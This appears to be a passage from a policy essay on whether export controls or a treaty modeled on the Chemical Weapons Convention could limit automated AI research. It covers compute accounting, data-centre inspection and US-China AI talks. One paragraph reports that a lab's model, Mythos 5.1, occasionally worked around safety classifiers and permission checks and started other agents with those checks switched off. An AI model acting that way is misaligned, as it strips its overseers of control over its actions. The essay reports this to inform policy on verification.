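AI research is also harder to control than encryption software or spyware. An encryption company had to export its product to make money from foreign buyers, so officials could require a licence at that point. Without exporting or selling anything, a frontier lab can choose an experiment, have its own agent write the code, run it on its own chips and use the result in its next model.

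Deemed-export rules cover only part of AI research. The June 2026 directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown notes, but not its American ones. Under a rule like that, two colleagues could run the same experiment and only one would need permission. Nationality may matter if the danger is that a foreign government will obtain the model, but it doesn't affect how much the experiment speeds up AI development.

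When a developer uses its own coding agent for research, there is no outside customer, which matters as much as the absence of a border. Export law relies heavily on sellers to ask who a buyer is and what the buyer will do. The 2021 exception for cybersecurity tools, for example, depends on what an exporter knows or has reason to know about the recipient. A developer using its own agent is both toolmaker and user, so it can't claim ignorance of the intended use, but there is no second company to ask questions or refuse the sale.

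Fable 5's safeguard illustrates the conflict. Anthropic introduced the safeguard because it worried about accelerating other developers, whose protections might be weaker than its own. That is no reason to limit Anthropic's own researchers, who used the underlying model extensively before its release. Even if Anthropic is right that its protections are better, a line that providers draw for their customers would not cover the labs with the strongest models, where automated research is probably most advanced.

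Labs keep some of the records an inspector would need. Anthropic monitors its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with those checks switched off. All of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. The records were detailed enough for Anthropic to find very uncommon behaviour. But Anthropic decided what to monitor and what to publish, and if a lab missed or tolerated forbidden research on its own computers, there would be no customer to report it.

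## Can rules made for exporters restrain rival states?

Export controls let a country deny technology to others while continuing to use it at home. The United States did not need China's consent to restrict chip sales to Chinese companies, and the restrictions placed no limit on American AI research. An agreement between the two countries to slow automated AI research would instead require each government to restrict its own laboratories and let its rival check that it had done so.

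An export control can succeed by keeping the supplier ahead, but mutual restraint is hard to sustain if either side thinks it is falling behind. Baker and colleagues warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Verifying mutual restraint is also more intrusive than licensing exports. An exporter reveals its plans to its own government, but an AI company might have to open its data centres to inspectors from the country it most wants to keep out.

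The two kinds of rule can still work together. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) proposes using export controls to keep chips and expertise from countries that refuse to join. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that if export controls concentrate chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part in monitoring. They also thought that strong chip controls and cybersecurity might keep the United States far enough ahead to manage frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. That would require a secure lead, but William Reinsch considers China close behind.

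### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee through which Western countries denied technology to the Soviet bloc. Its members include the United States, Japan, most of Europe, and Russia, which joined at the start. China, Israel and Belarus are not members.

SIPRI explains that any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a change to its common lists, which are politically but not legally binding. Members cannot veto one another's sales or review them in advance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They exchange information about some of the exports they approve or refuse, but Wassenaar has no inspectors to check that information and no penalties for members that sell too freely.

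Russia's membership lets the other members see some of its exports. But the Center says Russia has not become more careful about selling to unstable regions and has tended to use the information exchanges to gather intelligence. According to SIPRI, Russia vetoed several additions to the control list in 2025, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted those controls separately. They could do so because each supplier can restrict its own sales without Russia's help. An agreement on AI research could not bypass the United States or China in the same way, because they are the countries it would most need to restrain.

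Members also apply the same text differently. The 2013 entries on intrusion software took effect in Europe more than seven years before the United States had an equivalent. During that time, a company in Milan could need a licence under those entries for a sale that a competitor in Boston could make without one. A single government could also change its approach, as Italy did with Hacking Team. Some of this variation is deliberate. Kim found that the United States, the EU and China each wanted more autonomy in regulating surveillance technology.

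Differences in how governments interpret the same rule are a nuisance for exporters, but they could ruin an agreement between rivals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that would "materially advance" superintelligence. If one government applied those words to small experiments and another applied them only to large training runs, both could claim to be complying while the second did far more research.

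### How much cheating could an agreement survive?

The cryptography controls probably achieved some delay, which suggests that an export control can be worth having even if it leaks. Scher sets a stricter standard for a halt to superintelligence because he believes a superintelligent system developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. On that view, one successful secret project could defeat a treaty that everyone else obeyed.

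Scher also thinks that states have less to gain from cheating than they would with nuclear weapons, because a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers too. That risk would deter only governments that believed in it, because one that trusted its engineers to keep control might expect a decisive advantage from cheating.

But slowing AI research could be valuable even if some developers cheated. Scher argues for a treaty partly because researchers may need a long time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. He says a plan for American companies to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months for that work. If safety researchers need more time, a treaty that delayed superintelligence by five years would help even if it eventually failed.

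Suppose that the whole industry would take three years to build a dangerous system, and that a ban leaves one secret project with a tenth of the industry's effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the project needs 30 years. It would probably need less, because researchers in a large group duplicate some of each other's work. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of effort, the project needs about nine and a half years. Inspectors would have that long to find it, and other researchers could use the time to work on safety.

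Automated research would weaken this case for a leaky ban. If AI systems made the secret team ten times as productive, it would match the original industry and need only three years. It also matters who cheats. If the most careful laboratories stopped and a less careful one continued, the world would gain time, but the less careful one might build the first dangerous system. Baker and colleagues warn that, for some risks, one side's restraint could put it at a disadvantage without making anyone much safer.

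An agreement that states can evade is therefore most useful when the violators are small, slow and likely to be caught. Scher proposes responding to violations with closer inspection, then sanctions, and as a last resort destroying AI infrastructure. He cites the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent, but those were attacks on a weaker country. The United States and China would each run far greater risks in attacking the other.

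### A line by purpose that rivals accepted

The United States, Russia and China have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and defines its ban by purpose. The treaty prohibits toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

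The convention permits the chemicals only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so the owner's word is not enough. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in some inks and dyes, for example, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. If an ink factory bought a hundred times as much as its ink could contain, officials would have strong evidence of another purpose without having to establish the manager's intent.

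Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, add specific duties to the general ban. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most restricted chemicals, which include sarin and mustard gas. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must declare it, and a plant above ten tonnes can receive routine inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, including an undeclared one, an idea that the draft AI treaty borrows.

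The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers more than the chemicals listed in its schedules. Chlorine is not listed, because towns need it to purify water, but using it to poison people still violates the convention. A new nerve agent is also illegal as a weapon before any committee lists it. A rule on AI research would benefit from the same breadth, because new training methods appear faster than governments can agree on a list.

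The convention has not stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. In the convention's first 25 years, members accused one another of cheating but never requested a challenge inspection. Yet by 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Destroying those weapons was still worthwhile despite the attack on Douma, whereas Scher fears that a single violation of an AI treaty could undo everything the treaty had achieved.

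### What inspectors could learn from a data centre

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can identify a chemical in a laboratory and compare the amount a factory bought with the amount in its products, but they could not check a coding agent in these ways. Monitoring data centres could replace some of what the convention relies on, but not all of it.

| Support in the convention | Does software have it? | What data-centre monitoring could add |
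|---|---|---|
| Recognisable types | No, because one agent does both kinds of work | Little, unless inspectors can examine code or requests |
| Limits on quantity | No, because copies are nearly free | Limits on computing |
| Declarations | Yes, but the user can disguise the purpose | Registers of chips and the jobs they run |
| Routine inspections | Hardly, because a program can be anywhere | Visits, cameras and checks on a sample of jobs |
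| Challenge inspections | Hardly, because a hidden copy is easy to move | Searches of suspected secret sites |

Computing is the nearest equivalent to a quantity of chemicals. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs. Inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers that both countries trust, to check that the register is accurate. They then work out whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. (One chip running for an hour is a chip-hour.)

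For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 97% of those hours, 216,000 remain unexplained. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would take about 270,000 chip-hours at the speeds the treaty assumes. The operator could not hide a run that large within one month, but could spread it over two.

The same unexplained hours would allow about 80 runs at the treaty's lower limit of 10^22 operations, or about 800 experiments of 10^21 operations each, which was enough for about half of the methods Barnett studied. Accounting that is good enough to expose a large training run could therefore miss hundreds of useful research experiments.

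Another method would restrict how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates, while chips that run a finished model mostly receive and send text. So the restriction could hinder large training runs without shutting down a commercial coding agent. It would not stop a lab from testing an idea on a single group of chips, and better ways of training across scattered computers could make the restriction less effective.

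Neither method would reveal the purpose of a small job. A hospital that claimed to be fine-tuning a model on discharge letters would look suspicious if it used thousands of chips for months. But inspectors would have to examine the code, the data or the requests to the coding agent to distinguish genuine fine-tuning by the hospital from a frontier lab's first test of a training algorithm, and that would risk exposing trade secrets and patients' records.

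Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres. Large ones are easy to notice because one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Scher is less confident about finding small sites, and worries that both governments would divert some chips to secret projects before monitoring began.

Scher considers verification of the research ban one of the weakest parts of the plan. Verification would be easiest while the research depended on people, because by his estimate the top AI companies have only one or two thousand technical staff. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was running models to develop AI, which he expects to be much harder.

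### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not publicly agreed to slow its development. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

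The Trump administration calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean the talks are about the kind of system the draft treaty would ban. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' statements. In them, the governments promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", another meeting by or in November, and the incident channel. Neither passage mentions automated AI research, limits on development or inspections.

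On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

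Shared testing methods could still help a later agreement, because both governments would be less likely to disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold if they measured its ability to do AI research in the same way. An incident channel would also be useful if a company discovered that an agent had been running unauthorised experiments, but the September passages do not define an incident or require either government to report one.

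Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

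The agreement between Trump and Xi limits how armies use AI, and it would not restrict a laboratory that used AI to build better models. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even this narrower promise would be difficult to verify, because an officer who studies a proposed strike and one who approves it at a glance could leave the same record.

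The United States still uses export controls to deny computing power to Chinese AI companies, and its rule on rented chips took effect during the Shenzhen summit.
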